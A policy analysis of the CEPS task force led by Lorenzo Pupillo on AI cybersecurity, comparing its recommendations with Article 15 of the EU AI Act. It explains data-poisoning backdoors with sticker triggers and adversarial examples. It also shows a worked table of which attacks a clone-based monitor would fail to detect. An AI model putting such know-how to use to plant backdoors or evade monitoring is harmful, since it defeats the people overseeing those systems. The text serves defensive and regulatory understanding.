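# Lorenzo Pupillo and the CEPS task force on cybersecurity and robustness in the EU AI Act

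## Article 15 of the AI Act and the CEPS task force

Lorenzo Pupillo is an Italian economist who heads the cybersecurity initiative at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a policy research institute in Brussels. Between 2019 and 2021 he coordinated a CEPS task force on artificial intelligence and cybersecurity, which brought together companies, public bodies, academics and civil society groups. The European Commission published its draft AI Act on 21 April 2021, and Pupillo and three co-authors responded the same day in a CEPS commentary, *Artificial Intelligence and cybersecurity* (2021). They supported the draft but wrote that it "could more clearly state" some further steps towards secure AI systems, and offered the task force's recommendations as concrete guidance. The final report, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* by Pupillo, Fantin and colleagues (2021), published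 in May, repeated this judgement in nearly the same words.

Pupillo came to the subject from telecommunications, having worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories and then for many years at Telecom Italia, according to the biography on Columbia Business School's *Lorenzo Pupillo* page. At CEPS he has worked on studies for the Commission ahead of two EU cybersecurity laws: the NIS2 Directive, which covers operators in sectors such as energy and health, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital components. Pupillo's *Curriculum vitae* dates his arrival at CEPS to January 2017 and lists two earlier task forces he coordinated, on the disclosure of software vulnerabilities and on EU cyber defence. He is a policy economist rather than a machine-learning researcher, and the technical chapters of the 2021 report rely heavily on other people.

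### What Article 15 requires

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. The EU chose binding rules, while regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, as Smuha points out in the *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*.

Many of those rules concern high-risk AI systems, which must meet the Act's requirements before anyone may sell or use them. Some are stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Others are part of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The main responsibility falls on the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts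 it on the market under their own name. If a hospital buys a diagnostic tool, the provider is normally the firm that sells the tool under its brand.

No provider has yet had to comply with Article 15. A July 2026 amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, moved the start date for the stand-alone uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI inside regulated products is now 2 August 2028, according to the annotated text of *Article 15* at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

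Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The full wording is on the European Commission's *Article 15* page.

Accuracy, the simplest requirement, concerns how often the system gets its task right. A recruitment tool fails on accuracy if it ranks a well-qualified applicant near the bottom when nothing is broken and nobody is interfering. The Act sets no minimum accuracy level, but the provider must declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that accuracy is measured.

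Robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended despite errors, faults or unexpected or altered inputs. Software that reads X-rays well lacks robustness if it starts making mistakes when the hospital replaces its scanner and the new images are slightly darker. Article 15 mentions backups and fail-safe plans as remedies. It also requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to remove, or reduce as far as possible, feedback loops in which a system's biased outputs return to it as data. For example, a policing tool might send patrols to one district, where they would record more offences, and those records would lead the tool to send even more patrols.

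Cybersecurity, the third property, is resilience against outsiders who try to change a system's use, output or performance by exploiting its weak points. Those weak points need not be specific to AI. For example, an intruder could use a stolen password to get into a bank's credit-scoring system and raise a friend's score. Recital 76, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, covers attacks through the training data, the trained model and the ordinary computing infrastructure underneath (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

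Robustness and cybersecurity overlap in practice, and often the only difference is whether someone intended the failure. A camera may misread a road sign because snow covers half of it or because someone has stuck something on it, and the fault inside the model can be the same. Pupillo and colleagues use "robustness" for both cases.

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, the provider has to show through a conformity assessment that the system meets these requirements. Depending on the system, the provider or an outside body carries out the assessment. The provider then applies the CE marking, defined in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, to indicate that the system conforms.

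A word like "appropriate" gives an engineer little guidance, so harmonised standards, which are European technical standards, spell out the legal requirement in detail. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a provider who follows it has a presumption of compliance, which means the authorities start by assuming that the system satisfies the parts of the law the standard covers.

### Data poisoning and adversarial examples

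Article 15 names several kinds of attack specific to AI. Two of them, data poisoning and adversarial examples, were already in the proposal, and much of the task force's technical discussion is about them.

Pupillo and colleagues define an attack on an AI system as purposeful manipulation that causes it to malfunction. The definition is deliberately wide, since it does not require anyone to break into a computer. They borrow an example from French security experts who studied Covid-19 contact-tracing apps. Before an important match, an opponent leaves a phone next to a football player's phone for a while and then reports himself sick. The app registers a close contact and tells the player to quarantine, so the player misses the match even though the code worked as its programmers intended.

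That app followed rules that people had written. Machine-learning systems have further weak points because they get their rules from examples. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical weights using a large set of data until the model's answers are right often enough. The developer then usually freezes the weights and deploys the model. An attacker can therefore interfere during training or once the model is in use.

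An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model already in use misclassifies it. The task force calls this an input attack. The report's standard example is tape on a stop sign. It quotes Marcus Comiter of Harvard's Belfer Center, who also spoke to the task force, as saying that five centimetres of white tape on the sign's upper corner could make a model classify it as a green light. A human driver would still see a stop sign. The quotation illustrates a known weakness and does not describe a test by the task force.

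Unlike the tape, some input attacks are imperceptible to people. An attacker can change a few pixels in a photograph, or play sounds that are too high for people to hear but that a digital assistant's microphone picks up. Anyone who has a copy of the model can find the right alteration fairly easily, because standard optimisation methods will search for a change that produces the wrong answer. Copies are often easy to get, since companies publish many models as open source. Attackers without a copy can still work from the model's outputs or its training data.

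Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data so that the resulting model is flawed from the start. In the road sign example, an attacker could add a few hundred pictures of stop signs to the training set, each showing a small yellow sticker and labeled "speed limit". The model would learn to misread stop signs with the sticker but still read ordinary ones correctly, so routine tests may well miss the flaw. The attacker could then trigger the error by putting a yellow sticker on a real sign. Security researchers call this a backdoor, and according to the report's glossary, a small share of poisoned examples is enough to plant one. Pupillo and colleagues give a military example, a detector of enemy aircraft that an attacker has trained to overlook certain planes. They add that the attacker may never touch the dataset, because it can be enough to stage what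 the data collectors will record.

Data poisoning and adversarial examples are easy to confuse, and the report does so once. Its paraphrase of the proposal describes poisoned training data as "designed to cause the model to make a mistake", which is the Act's phrase for adversarial examples. The technical chapter distinguishes the two attacks correctly.

Pupillo and colleagues conclude that a software patch will not fix either problem, because the defect lies in data the model has already learned from or in an object on the street. This is right about patches in the usual sense of corrected code, though a developer who discovers the poisoning can clean the data, retrain the model and distribute the new version. Their broader point is harder to dispute. The owner of an AI system also has to defend the history of its training data and its surroundings, where a strip of tape can work as an attack.

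### The task force and its texts

By the report's count, half of the CEPS task force's 34 members were private organisations. The rest were eight EU institutions, five universities and think tanks, two civil society groups, one international body and one multilateral body. The private organisations included Microsoft, SAP, Huawei, Visa and JP Morgan, as well as F-Secure, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Vectra, which sell security products. The task force also had an advisory board made up of Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School in Berlin, Mariarosaria Taddeo of the University of Oxford, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and Marc Stoecklin of IBM.

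Those listed as members of the task force did not necessarily endorse its recommendations. ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency), NATO and the European Central Bank each sent an observer, and an official of the Council of the EU took part in a personal capacity. The Commission, which was to write the AI Act proposal, had a member in the group and two officials among the invited speakers.

According to CEPS's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* page, the group met four times. Members reviewed the field on 10 September 2019, discussed the use of AI for cyber defence on 29 October, and discussed the security of AI itself, including data poisoning and adversarial examples, on 5 December. At the last meeting, on 22 January 2020, they presented a first paper to Commission officials. The work then moved online because of the pandemic and continued until March 2021.

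Four rapporteurs were responsible for the final report: Pupillo; Stefano Fantin, a legal researcher at KU Leuven; Afonso Ferreira, a research director at the French research centre CNRS; and Carolina Polito, a research assistant at CEPS. In the preface, Pupillo names nine other people who drafted selected sections. Three sat on the advisory board, one was David Clark of MIT, and the remaining five worked for Microsoft, McAfee, Vectra, Palo Alto Networks and F-Secure. These five had relevant expertise, but their employers also had a commercial stake in how Europe would regulate and buy secure AI. Four of the seventeen recommendations have footnotes recording concerns from unnamed participants. A sentence in the report may therefore be the view of the rapporteurs, of one contributor or of most of the group, and only some sections have a credit that shows which.

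Pupillo's position on the Act has to be pieced together from four joint texts. The earliest, *CEPS Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (Pupillo, Ferreira and Fantin, 2020), dates from January 2020, before the Act was proposed. It assessed the pilot version of a 131-item checklist for trustworthy AI by the High-Level Expert Group, a body of more than 50 members that had issued ethics guidelines in April 2019. Among other things, the paper examined whether the items took account of how AI attacks differ from traditional cyberattacks, and whether small firms could apply them. Homo Digitalis, a civil society group that contributed to this paper for the January meeting, reported very positive feedback from Lucilla Sioli, then the Commission's director for AI and digital industry.

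The four rapporteurs' commentary followed on 21 April 2021. They described it as a distillation of conclusions the task force had already reached, and the group's work had ended the month before. The task force had therefore worked out what it thought secure AI needed before the rapporteurs compared the Commission's proposal with those conclusions. Pupillo and colleagues published the full report on 28 May 2021, with a short passage on the proposal in its introduction.

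The last of the four, Polito and Pupillo's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2024), appeared in the journal *Intereconomics* on 16 February 2024. The EU had reached a provisional deal on the Act the previous December but had not yet formally adopted it. Polito and Pupillo returned to data poisoning and input attacks, added the risks of generative systems such as ChatGPT, and wrote that the Act's success would depend on how it worked in practice. Pupillo appears to have published nothing on the Act as sole author, and his remark in Vectra's *New think tank report shapes EU thinking on AI and cybersecurity* concerns the task force's report rather than the Act.

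## What the task force said a secure AI system needs

The task force began by commenting on the High-Level Expert Group's checklist for trustworthy AI. The group piloted the 131-item list from 26 June to 1 December 2019, according to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Pupillo and colleagues evaluated the list in January 2020. Some of their criteria were legal or practical, such as whether an item referred to existing law or only to moral principles, whether a developer could easily measure the answer, and whether the item would create obstacles for industry. The most relevant criterion here was whether the items reflected the differences between attacks on AI and ordinary cyberattacks.

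A company with good firewalls and strong passwords might tick a box marked "cyber-attacks" without having considered attacks such as tape on a stop sign. The pilot list went somewhat further than that. PANELFIT's *Checklist*, a data protection guide with closely similar items, includes "data pollution" among the vulnerabilities to consider, as well as the system's behaviour in unexpected situations. But a ticked box does not show how the developer checked for these problems. The expert group presented its final list on 17 July 2020, after more than 350 stakeholders had taken part in the pilot, according to the European Commission's *AI HLEG* page. With so many contributors, it is hard to credit any one change to the task force. The task force's report of May 2021 was much more specific about what developers should do.

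### Reliability rather than trustworthiness

The task force recommended that standards and certification aim for reliability rather than the "trustworthy AI" that the expert group and the Commission wanted. Pupillo still preferred the word "reliability" in 2024. The argument for it comes from *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword* (Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi, 2019). Taddeo sat on the task force's advisory board and contributed the section of the 2021 report that sets out this argument.

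In their usage, trusting a system means handing it a task with little or no control over how it does the work, while relying on it means keeping some control, including the power to stop it. A hospital trusts its software if it lets the software send patients home without anyone looking at their scans. It relies on the software if a radiologist checks the results and can switch the software off.

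The reasoning starts with testing. To be sure that a system is robust, an engineer would have to try every alteration an attacker might make. If an attacker can only leave each pixel of a tiny 28-by-28 greyscale image alone or make it one shade lighter, there are 2^784 possible versions, a number with 237 digits. Most would be harmless, but nobody can check them all, so nobody can fully assess the system's robustness.

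A good track record does not solve this, because a model with a backdoor works normally until the attacker uses the trigger. Even then the change may be slight. Taddeo and colleagues cite research in which specially made eyeglasses led an image recognition system to misidentify the wearer, and they suggest that a similar trick might get an intruder into a building without raising an alert. Calling a system trustworthy partly means predicting that it will behave as expected. They argue that handing over control is unjustified if nobody can work out how likely that is. They conclude that people can still delegate tasks to AI but must keep monitoring it as long as it is in use.

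The problem is worse for systems that keep learning after launch. The security company F-Secure, which wrote the relevant section of Pupillo and colleagues' report, notes that the same input can produce a different output once the system has learned more, so testers would need to try every possible input in every possible order. F-Secure's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post offensive messages in 2016. Microsoft shut it down within a day.

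The argument's weak step is concluding that we cannot assess robustness because we cannot test everything. Engineers cannot usually try every input to ordinary software either. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes two ways of evaluating a model without trying every input. One is to prove that no alteration below a certain size can change the answer, which is sound but much harder. The other is to attack the model and see how small a successful alteration can be, but the engineer learns little if the attacks are weak. Some assessment is therefore possible. There is still a case for continued control, because a partial assessment leaves some risk, but the amount of control could reasonably depend on how good the assessment is.

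The task force and the Commission also disagree less than their choice of words suggests. The Commission's proposal already required human oversight of high-risk systems, so the Commission did not use "trustworthy" to mean free of control.

Taddeo and colleagues wrote their requirements for AI that does cybersecurity work, such as spotting intruders on a network. They wanted critical infrastructure and national defence to meet them in full, but accepted that the cost might be too high for average commercial products. The task force likewise made its reliability recommendation for the use of AI in cybersecurity, and listed its measures for securing AI separately. The point about untestable inputs applies just as well to a recruitment tool, but round-the-clock monitoring is harder to justify where a failure would do less harm.

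### Deciding whether to use AI at all

The task force wanted everyone involved in developing or deploying an AI system to carry out a suitability test before anyone adopts it. The test, which was Marcus Comiter's idea, weighs five factors: value, ease of attack, damage, opportunity cost and alternatives. Pupillo and colleagues explain each factor but do not work through a case, so the following illustration is invented.

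A hospital is considering a tool that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and moves suspected cases to the top of the radiologists' queue.

- **Value:** At night, urgent patients would get a diagnosis in minutes rather than hours.
- **Ease of attack:** The supplier trained the model on a public collection of scans and published the model itself, so an attacker could practise on an exact copy.
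- **Damage:** A patient could die if the tool misses a collapsed lung. Forty other hospitals use the same model, so one flaw could affect all of them.
- **Opportunity cost:** If the hospital rejects the tool, the present delays continue, and they harm patients too.
- **Alternatives:** The hospital could hire a second night radiologist.

Pupillo and colleagues describe a range of possible results, from full human control to full autonomy, and the hospital could choose a point in between. For example, it might let the tool reorder the queue but still have a radiologist read every scan. An attacker who altered a scan could then delay a diagnosis but would find it much harder to prevent one. The test covers only the system's stated purpose, so if the hospital later wanted the tool to clear patients for discharge, it would have to repeat the test.

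Some members doubted that this was feasible. They argued that, with AI spreading so fast, requiring a test for every system would stifle innovation. The objection is fair against the recommendation as written, which makes no exception for trivial uses, but it is much weaker for a tool like this one. A bigger weakness is that the test has no scale or weights, and the people who carry it out may already want the system. Pupillo and colleagues complain that many companies adopt AI for reputational and competitive reasons without properly considering the alternatives. Such a company could easily fill in all five headings to suit itself.

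### Building and documenting the system

For AI that protects critical infrastructure, Taddeo and colleagues recommend in-house development, in which a reliable supplier designs and trains the model, collects and checks its own data, and stores the data securely. They worry that a breach at a cloud company could give an attacker both the model and the training data. They cite a study of a drug-dosage system in which adding 8% erroneous data changed the dosage by about 75% for half of the patients. In-house development would rule out many attacks that depend on internet connections, though they acknowledge it would not stop every attack. It would not protect against an altered road sign, and small companies may not be able to afford it.

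The task force also wanted security work to start when a project is still an idea and to continue after launch. The report's example, based on contributions from Joanna Bryson and Martin Dion, lists tasks for each stage. Developers first decide how much the system may do on its own. They design a kill switch, save successive versions of the model as it learns, and confirm before launch that they have a plan for incidents. An organisation that later removes the human check from an automated process should assess the risks again.

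Pupillo and colleagues want developers to log who changed what, when and why, and to keep the model's parameters, training procedure and evidence of testing. They also ask for secure records of origin ("cybersecure pedigrees") for software libraries and training data. Life-critical systems such as surgical robots would need detailed logs of what they do. For less critical systems, Pupillo and colleagues would consider the volume of data before requiring such logs, because the cost of logging could give large companies an unfair advantage.

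Some members questioned whether the demand for testing records was proportionate and found it intrusive, especially given the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. This is a difficulty for the X-ray tool, since keeping its tests for reuse could mean keeping patients' scans. Members also raised doubts about the feasibility and cost of making models fully auditable after a failure.

Good records help an investigator find out when a model changed, and they make it harder to slip poisoned data into a training set. But they cannot show that the data are true. David Clark of MIT writes in his section of the report that "encrypted lies are still lies". He mentions a man who pulled a wagon of 99 mobile phones down a street at walking pace and fooled Google Maps into reporting a traffic jam. The phones really were moving slowly down the street, so a record of where the data came from would have looked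 sound.

Other measures are meant to strengthen the model itself. In adversarial training, developers create altered inputs and add them to the training data so that the model learns to process them correctly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that one version could stop most adversarial examples but would need a larger network. Taddeo and colleagues warn that the benefit depends on how sophisticated the simulated attacker is, and want standards to set a suitable level. Otherwise, a developer could train against weak attacks and still claim to have followed the advice.

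The recommendations also include defensive distillation, which has a much poorer record. Developers train one network and record the probability it assigns to each possible answer, for example 90% "stop sign" and 10% "speed limit". They then train a second network on those probabilities instead of the plain labels, hoping that it will be harder to fool. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the technique worked against two known methods of attack.

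Carlini and Wagner showed the following month that this success was misleading. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but their three new attacks succeeded on 100% of images, with or without distillation. They assumed that the attacker knew everything about the model, which they considered realistic because earlier research had shown that an attacker can train a substitute model by querying the original and use it to prepare the attack.

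Pupillo and colleagues nevertheless recommended defensive distillation without a warning in May 2021, almost five years later. This is the clearest technical mistake in the recommendations. A developer who followed the advice and tested only against the older attacks would have thought the system was far safer than it was.

### Monitoring the system in use

Since no defence stops every attack, the task force wanted continuous monitoring after launch. Its most distinctive proposal, also from Taddeo and colleagues, is that the provider keep a clone of the system in a controlled environment and regularly subject it to simulated attacks. The clone's behaviour serves as the baseline, and the provider gets an alert if the deployed system departs from it by more than a set threshold. A threshold of zero may cause too many alarms, while a high one lets real problems go undetected. Taddeo and colleagues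 think zero could work for systems that are developed in-house and have had adversarial training.

The task force does not say whether the clone should receive the same inputs as the deployed system, which matters a good deal. Suppose the X-ray tool and its clone read the same 1,000 scans each day, and the hospital gets an alert if they disagree on more than five. The numbers below are invented and leave out ordinary mistakes, which identical copies would share.

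| What the attacker does | Errors by the tool | Errors by the clone | Disagreements | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the deployed model | 12 | 0 | 12 | Yes |
| Changes the deployed model more subtly | 3 | 0 | 3 | No |
| Alters scans before both copies read them | 12 | 12 | 0 | No |
| Poisons the training data before the provider makes the clone | 12 | 12 | 0 | No |

A threshold of zero would catch the subtle change to the deployed model, but no threshold would catch the altered scans or the poisoned training data, the two attacks that worried the task force most, because the clone and the deployed model would make the same mistakes. Replacing the clone with a different model would only partly help, since Carlini and Wagner note that an input altered to fool one model often fools others.

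The hospital could instead give the clone only clean test scans and compare overall rates. If the clone normally marks 50 scans in 1,000 as urgent and the deployed tool marks only 38 of a day's 1,000, someone may be hiding 12 urgent cases. One such day proves little, because a shortfall that large would also occur by chance on about one day in twenty. After ten such days, the tool would have marked 380 scans instead of about 500, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. This method can reveal both altered scans and poisoned data if the mix of patients stays the same, but the tool would have missed about 120 urgent cases during those ten days.

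Identical copies also make the same ordinary errors, so the hospital cannot use the clone to find out how often the tool is wrong. None of the seventeen recommendations is about how accurate a system should be or how to measure accuracy, although Article 15 requires accuracy as well as robustness and cybersecurity.

Pupillo and colleagues recognise that a monitoring system "could itself be biased or flawed", and they suggest other measures besides the clone. F-Secure recommends checking whether incoming data resemble what the system has seen before, tracking changes in the model's parameters, and comparing the system's current decisions with those it made before launch. The input check might catch a crude alteration that a clone would miss, but a change of a few pixels is harder to spot.

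The task force also recommended detection mechanisms that warn a company of an attack and activate a fallback plan. Some members replied that the technology might not be mature enough, and research from the time supports them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that an attack developed by Carlini and Wagner got past ten detection methods. That result dates from 2017, so it is relevant to what the task force could reasonably promise in 2021, but it does not show how well newer detectors work.

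A fallback plan that depends on a person taking over can run into what Pupillo and colleagues call the "half-automation problem", in which people stop paying attention because the system nearly always works without their help. In simulator studies, professional truck drivers responded well when they had enough warning and the situation was not critical. A driver with only a few seconds to react would probably not keep the car on the road. A fallback is easier for the X-ray tool, because the radiologists could go back to reading scans in order of arrival.

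Finally, the task force wanted each organisation to have an incident-response plan and a map of which systems share the same data or model. If the hospital found poisoned data behind its X-ray tool, the supplier could use the map to find and warn the forty other hospitals at risk.

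## How the recommendations compare with the final Act

In April 2021, Pupillo and his fellow rapporteurs wrote that the proposal "could more clearly state" some additional steps. They listed measures for developers, including secure logs, records of origin and defensive distillation, but did not suggest new wording for the proposal. Five weeks later, the full report added attack detection, incident-response plans and the suitability test.

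The proposal required providers to protect high-risk systems against poisoned data and adversarial examples but gave them little guidance on how to do so, so the complaint was fair about attacks. It was less fair about documentation, because Annex IV of the proposal, which sets out what a provider's technical file must contain, already covered the system's architecture, the origin of the training data and the test reports.

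### What changed in Article 15

The biggest change is in what a provider must do about attacks. The proposal called for measures, "where appropriate", to prevent and control them. The final text, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" them. Under the proposal, the supplier of the hospital's X-ray tool could have concentrated on strengthening the model before sale. Under the final Act, it may also need a way to detect that someone is altering scans and a plan for responding. The final text keeps the words "where appropriate", so not every provider needs every measure.

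The final Act also names more kinds of attack, including model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components. Developers often start from a model that someone else trained, and a backdoor in that model can survive in the new system even if the developer's own data are clean.

The final Act also adds confidentiality attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) describes these as attempts to extract information about the training data or the model itself. For example, an attacker might work out whether a particular patient's scan was in the training set. A stolen copy of the model also makes input attacks easier to prepare. The Act now uses the term "model evasion" alongside "adversarial examples", but both mean the same thing.

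A smaller edit added "outputs" to the things that attackers must not be able to alter. For example, an attacker who raises one friend's credit score changes an output but hardly affects the system's overall performance.

For robustness, the proposal required systems to be "resilient" to errors and faults, while the final Act requires them to be "as resilient as possible" and adds a duty to take technical and organisational measures. The rule on feedback loops also became stricter. The proposal required providers of systems that keep learning only to address biased outputs with appropriate measures, while the final Act requires them to eliminate or reduce the risk of such loops as far as possible. In a January 2022 note, the Council of the EU (2022), which represents the member states' governments, had described an earlier change to this rule as a clarification.

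The new paragraph on benchmarks requires the Commission, rather than providers, to encourage, "as appropriate", the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy, robustness and other aspects of performance. The paragraph does not mention cybersecurity, and adversarial examples fall under cybersecurity in Article 15, so it is unclear whether the benchmarks will cover the attacks that most concerned the task force.

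Under the proposal, a system's level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity had to be appropriate "in the light of" its intended purpose. The final Act drops this qualification, but the change makes little practical difference because Article 8 requires providers to take account of both the intended purpose and the state of the art.

### The recommendations one by one

The table compares the task force's main recommendations with the proposal and with the Act as adopted in 2024. "Full" means the final Act requires the substance of the measure, and "partial" means it requires some of it. "None" means the Act does not require the measure, although a provider could still use it to comply.

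| Recommendation | Proposal | Final Act | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect attacks and activate a fallback plan | Prevent and control attacks (Art. 15(4)); backup or fail-safe plans optional (Art. 15(3)) | Also detect, respond to and resolve attacks (Art. 15(5)); backup or fail-safe plans still optional (Art. 15(4)) | Partial |
| Manage security over the whole life cycle | Risk management (Art. 9), consistent performance (Art. 15(1)), quality management (Art. 17), monitoring after sale (Art. 61) | The same duties (Arts 9, 15(1), 17 and 72) | Full |
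| Document design and testing | Technical file (Art. 11, Annex IV) | Technical file, now including cybersecurity measures (Art. 11, Annex IV) | Full |
| Log development changes and operation | Automatic logs of operation (Arts 12 and 20) | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months (Arts 12 and 19) | Partial |
| Record the origins of code and data | Data governance (Art. 10); origin of training data (Annex IV) | Origin of data now also in Art. 10(2); no equivalent for software libraries | Partial |
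| Build in a stop function | Stop button or similar (Art. 14(4)(e)) | The same, bringing the system to a safe state (Art. 14(4)(e)) | Full |
| Plan for incidents and map shared data and models | Corrective action (Art. 21); incident reports (Art. 62) | Corrective action (Art. 20); incident reports (Art. 73); response to attacks (Art. 15(5)); no map | Partial |
| Carry out a suitability test before adoption | Risk management (Art. 9) | Risk management (Art. 9); fundamental rights assessment by some users (Art. 27) | Partial |
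| Use adversarial training | Not named | Not named | None |
| Monitor the system against a clone | Not named | Not named | None |
| Test security in public procurement | No specific rule | No specific rule | None |
| Aim for reliability rather than trustworthiness | Trustworthy AI as the aim; human oversight (Art. 14) | Trustworthy AI as the aim (Art. 1); human oversight (Art. 14) | Partial |

The three recommendations with full counterparts in the final Act already had them in the proposal. The final Act slightly improved the stop function by requiring the system to halt in a safe state, since a car that switches itself off on a motorway can still be dangerous. Other parts of the oversight article became milder. The proposal required the people overseeing a system to "fully understand" what it could and could not do, while the final Act requires only that they "properly" understand it. The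 Council of the EU said its changes to the article were partly meant to keep the requirements from being "too excessive".

The Act's automatic logs record what a system does in operation. Pupillo and colleagues wanted those logs too, but also a record of changes during development, which would help to identify an insider who had tampered with a model. They also wanted detailed operating logs for life-critical systems generally, but the Act prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification.

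The gap on software libraries matters less than it appears to in the table, because the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital components to list the software components in each product. A buyer can use this list to check whether a product contains a library known to be compromised, though the list doesn't fully record where the components came from.

The final Act omits much of the suitability test. Article 9 requires the provider to identify and reduce the risks of a system it has already decided to sell. It does not require the hospital to consider whether a second night radiologist would be better than the X-ray tool. The fundamental rights assessment comes closer, because the user carries it out before deployment, but it covers possible harm to people and does not compare the system with alternatives.

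Public buyers benefit from Article 15 whenever they buy a high-risk system. The task force's procurement recommendation would have covered more purchases, since governments also buy many AI systems that the Act does not class as high-risk.

### Did the task force influence the Act?

Most of the matches were in the Commission's text before the task force published its final report, so the report cannot have caused them. The group could have had some influence earlier, through its January 2020 paper and its contacts with the Commission.

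But the Commission had other sources for the same ideas. Pupillo and colleagues recount that its Joint Research Centre had acknowledged in 2018 that machine learning was often not robust against malicious attacks, and had called for more research on defences. Nolte and colleagues trace Article 15 to the High-Level Expert Group's 2019 guidelines, which already included resilience to attack, and then through the Commission's White Paper of February 2020. The expert group and the task force were reading much of the same research, so they could easily have reached similar conclusions independently.

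Only the later changes could reflect the final report. The wording on detection and response, the additional attack types and the benchmarks paragraph came from the Parliament's side of the negotiations. The Parliament adopted its amendments to the proposal in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary.

Of these changes, only the one on detection and response closely matches a recommendation. None of the seventeen recommendations proposes benchmarks or deals directly with confidentiality attacks. The one match is weak evidence of influence, because security specialists routinely divide their work into prevention, detection and response. The task force's report has a table of ordinary network security techniques arranged that way. The measures the rapporteurs put forward on the day of the proposal, such as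 records of origin for software libraries, are largely absent from the final Article 15.

Many other people were also working on the text. In a draft opinion for the Parliament's industry committee, the member in charge wanted "high but realistic standards" for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (European Parliament, 2022). The member states' ambassadors unanimously backed a version on 18 November 2022, after several rounds of compromise texts and written comments (Council of the EU, 2022).

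The Act moved in a direction the task force favoured, but there is no good evidence that the task force influenced it. The European Defence Agency hosts a copy of the task force's report on its website, so the report did circulate among EU bodies. However, no Commission, Parliament or Council document appears to credit the task force with a change to Article 15. A citation by ENISA or the Joint Research Centre would only be evidence that specialists had read the report.

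### How much detail belongs in the law

The rapporteurs wanted a clearer text, but their measures may not have belonged in the Act itself. The best argument for leaving such details out is that defensive distillation was on the rapporteurs' list almost five years after Carlini and Wagner had defeated it. If the Commission had copied the list into Article 15, providers would have been legally required to use a broken defence until the EU amended the Act.

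Attackers also adapt to whatever defence becomes common. Nolte and colleagues call this an arms race and consider it infeasible to anticipate every attack. The task force did not consider its own list complete either, and noted in a footnote to its report that further study would be required.

Nolte and colleagues, who work at the University of Tübingen and IBM Research, show that a provider will find it hard to tell from Article 15 when it has done enough to comply. The Act does not define robustness, "consistent" performance, "lifecycle" or "model flaws". The last term could mean ordinary coding errors or any weakness in a model that an attacker can exploit. The researchers favour the second reading because the phrase comes at the end of a list of attacks.

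Robustness is hard to measure even when the term seems clear. Researchers often measure it by comparing a model's accuracy on normal inputs with its accuracy on altered ones, so the result depends on which measure of accuracy they choose. In a hypothetical example, the X-ray tool reads 1,000 scans, of which 50 are urgent, and then another 1,000 with the same mix from a new scanner.

| | Old scanner | New scanner |
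|---|---|---|
| Urgent scans correctly marked | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Other scans correctly left alone | 930 of 950 | 930 of 950 |
| All scans correctly classified | 97.5% | 96.0% |
| Urgent scans found | 90% | 60% |

The tool's overall accuracy has fallen by only 1.5 percentage points, so it looks robust by that measure, but it now misses 20 urgent patients instead of 5. Article 15 lets the provider choose the measure, and the provider has an obvious reason to prefer overall accuracy.

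The required level of protection is also uncertain. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors but only "resilient" against attacks, and Nolte and colleagues infer that the standard for attacks is slightly lower. They suggest this is because providers have less control over attackers than over faults. Oddly, the provider of a camera that misreads a road sign would then face a stricter standard if snow covered the sign than if someone had put a sticker on it.

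It can be hard to tell which weaknesses are specific to AI. Nolte and colleagues suggest imagining that the model is replaced with rules written by people, and asking whether the weakness would disappear. If a bank replaced its credit model this way, poisoned training data would no longer matter, but a stolen password would still work. By this test, the trick with the football player's contact-tracing app was not an AI-specific attack, since the app already followed human-written rules. Article 15's general duty to resist attacks covers both kinds of weakness in a high-risk system, but its list of particular attacks applies only to the AI-specific kind.

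Another gap concerns the task force's incident-response plan, which is largely an organisational measure that assigns roles in an emergency. Article 15 requires organisational measures for robustness but mentions only technical solutions for cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether providers must also take organisational measures against attacks. Article 26 does require organisations that use high-risk systems to take organisational measures to ensure they follow the provider's instructions.

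Article 15 applies to whole systems, whereas much of the research on defences is about models. Nolte and colleagues, citing the Joint Research Centre's 2023 guidance on the Act's cybersecurity requirement, note that a system may also include sensors, databases, network connections and a user interface. They conclude that a provider must assess each component and then combine the results. For the X-ray tool, a model that resists altered scans would not be enough if an intruder could rewrite the queue in the hospital's database.

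Nolte and colleagues want standards, Commission guidelines and benchmarks to supply the missing detail, since these are easier to update than a law. They accept that such documents can also fall behind the technology. The documents can also be late. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" partly to delays in preparing standards.

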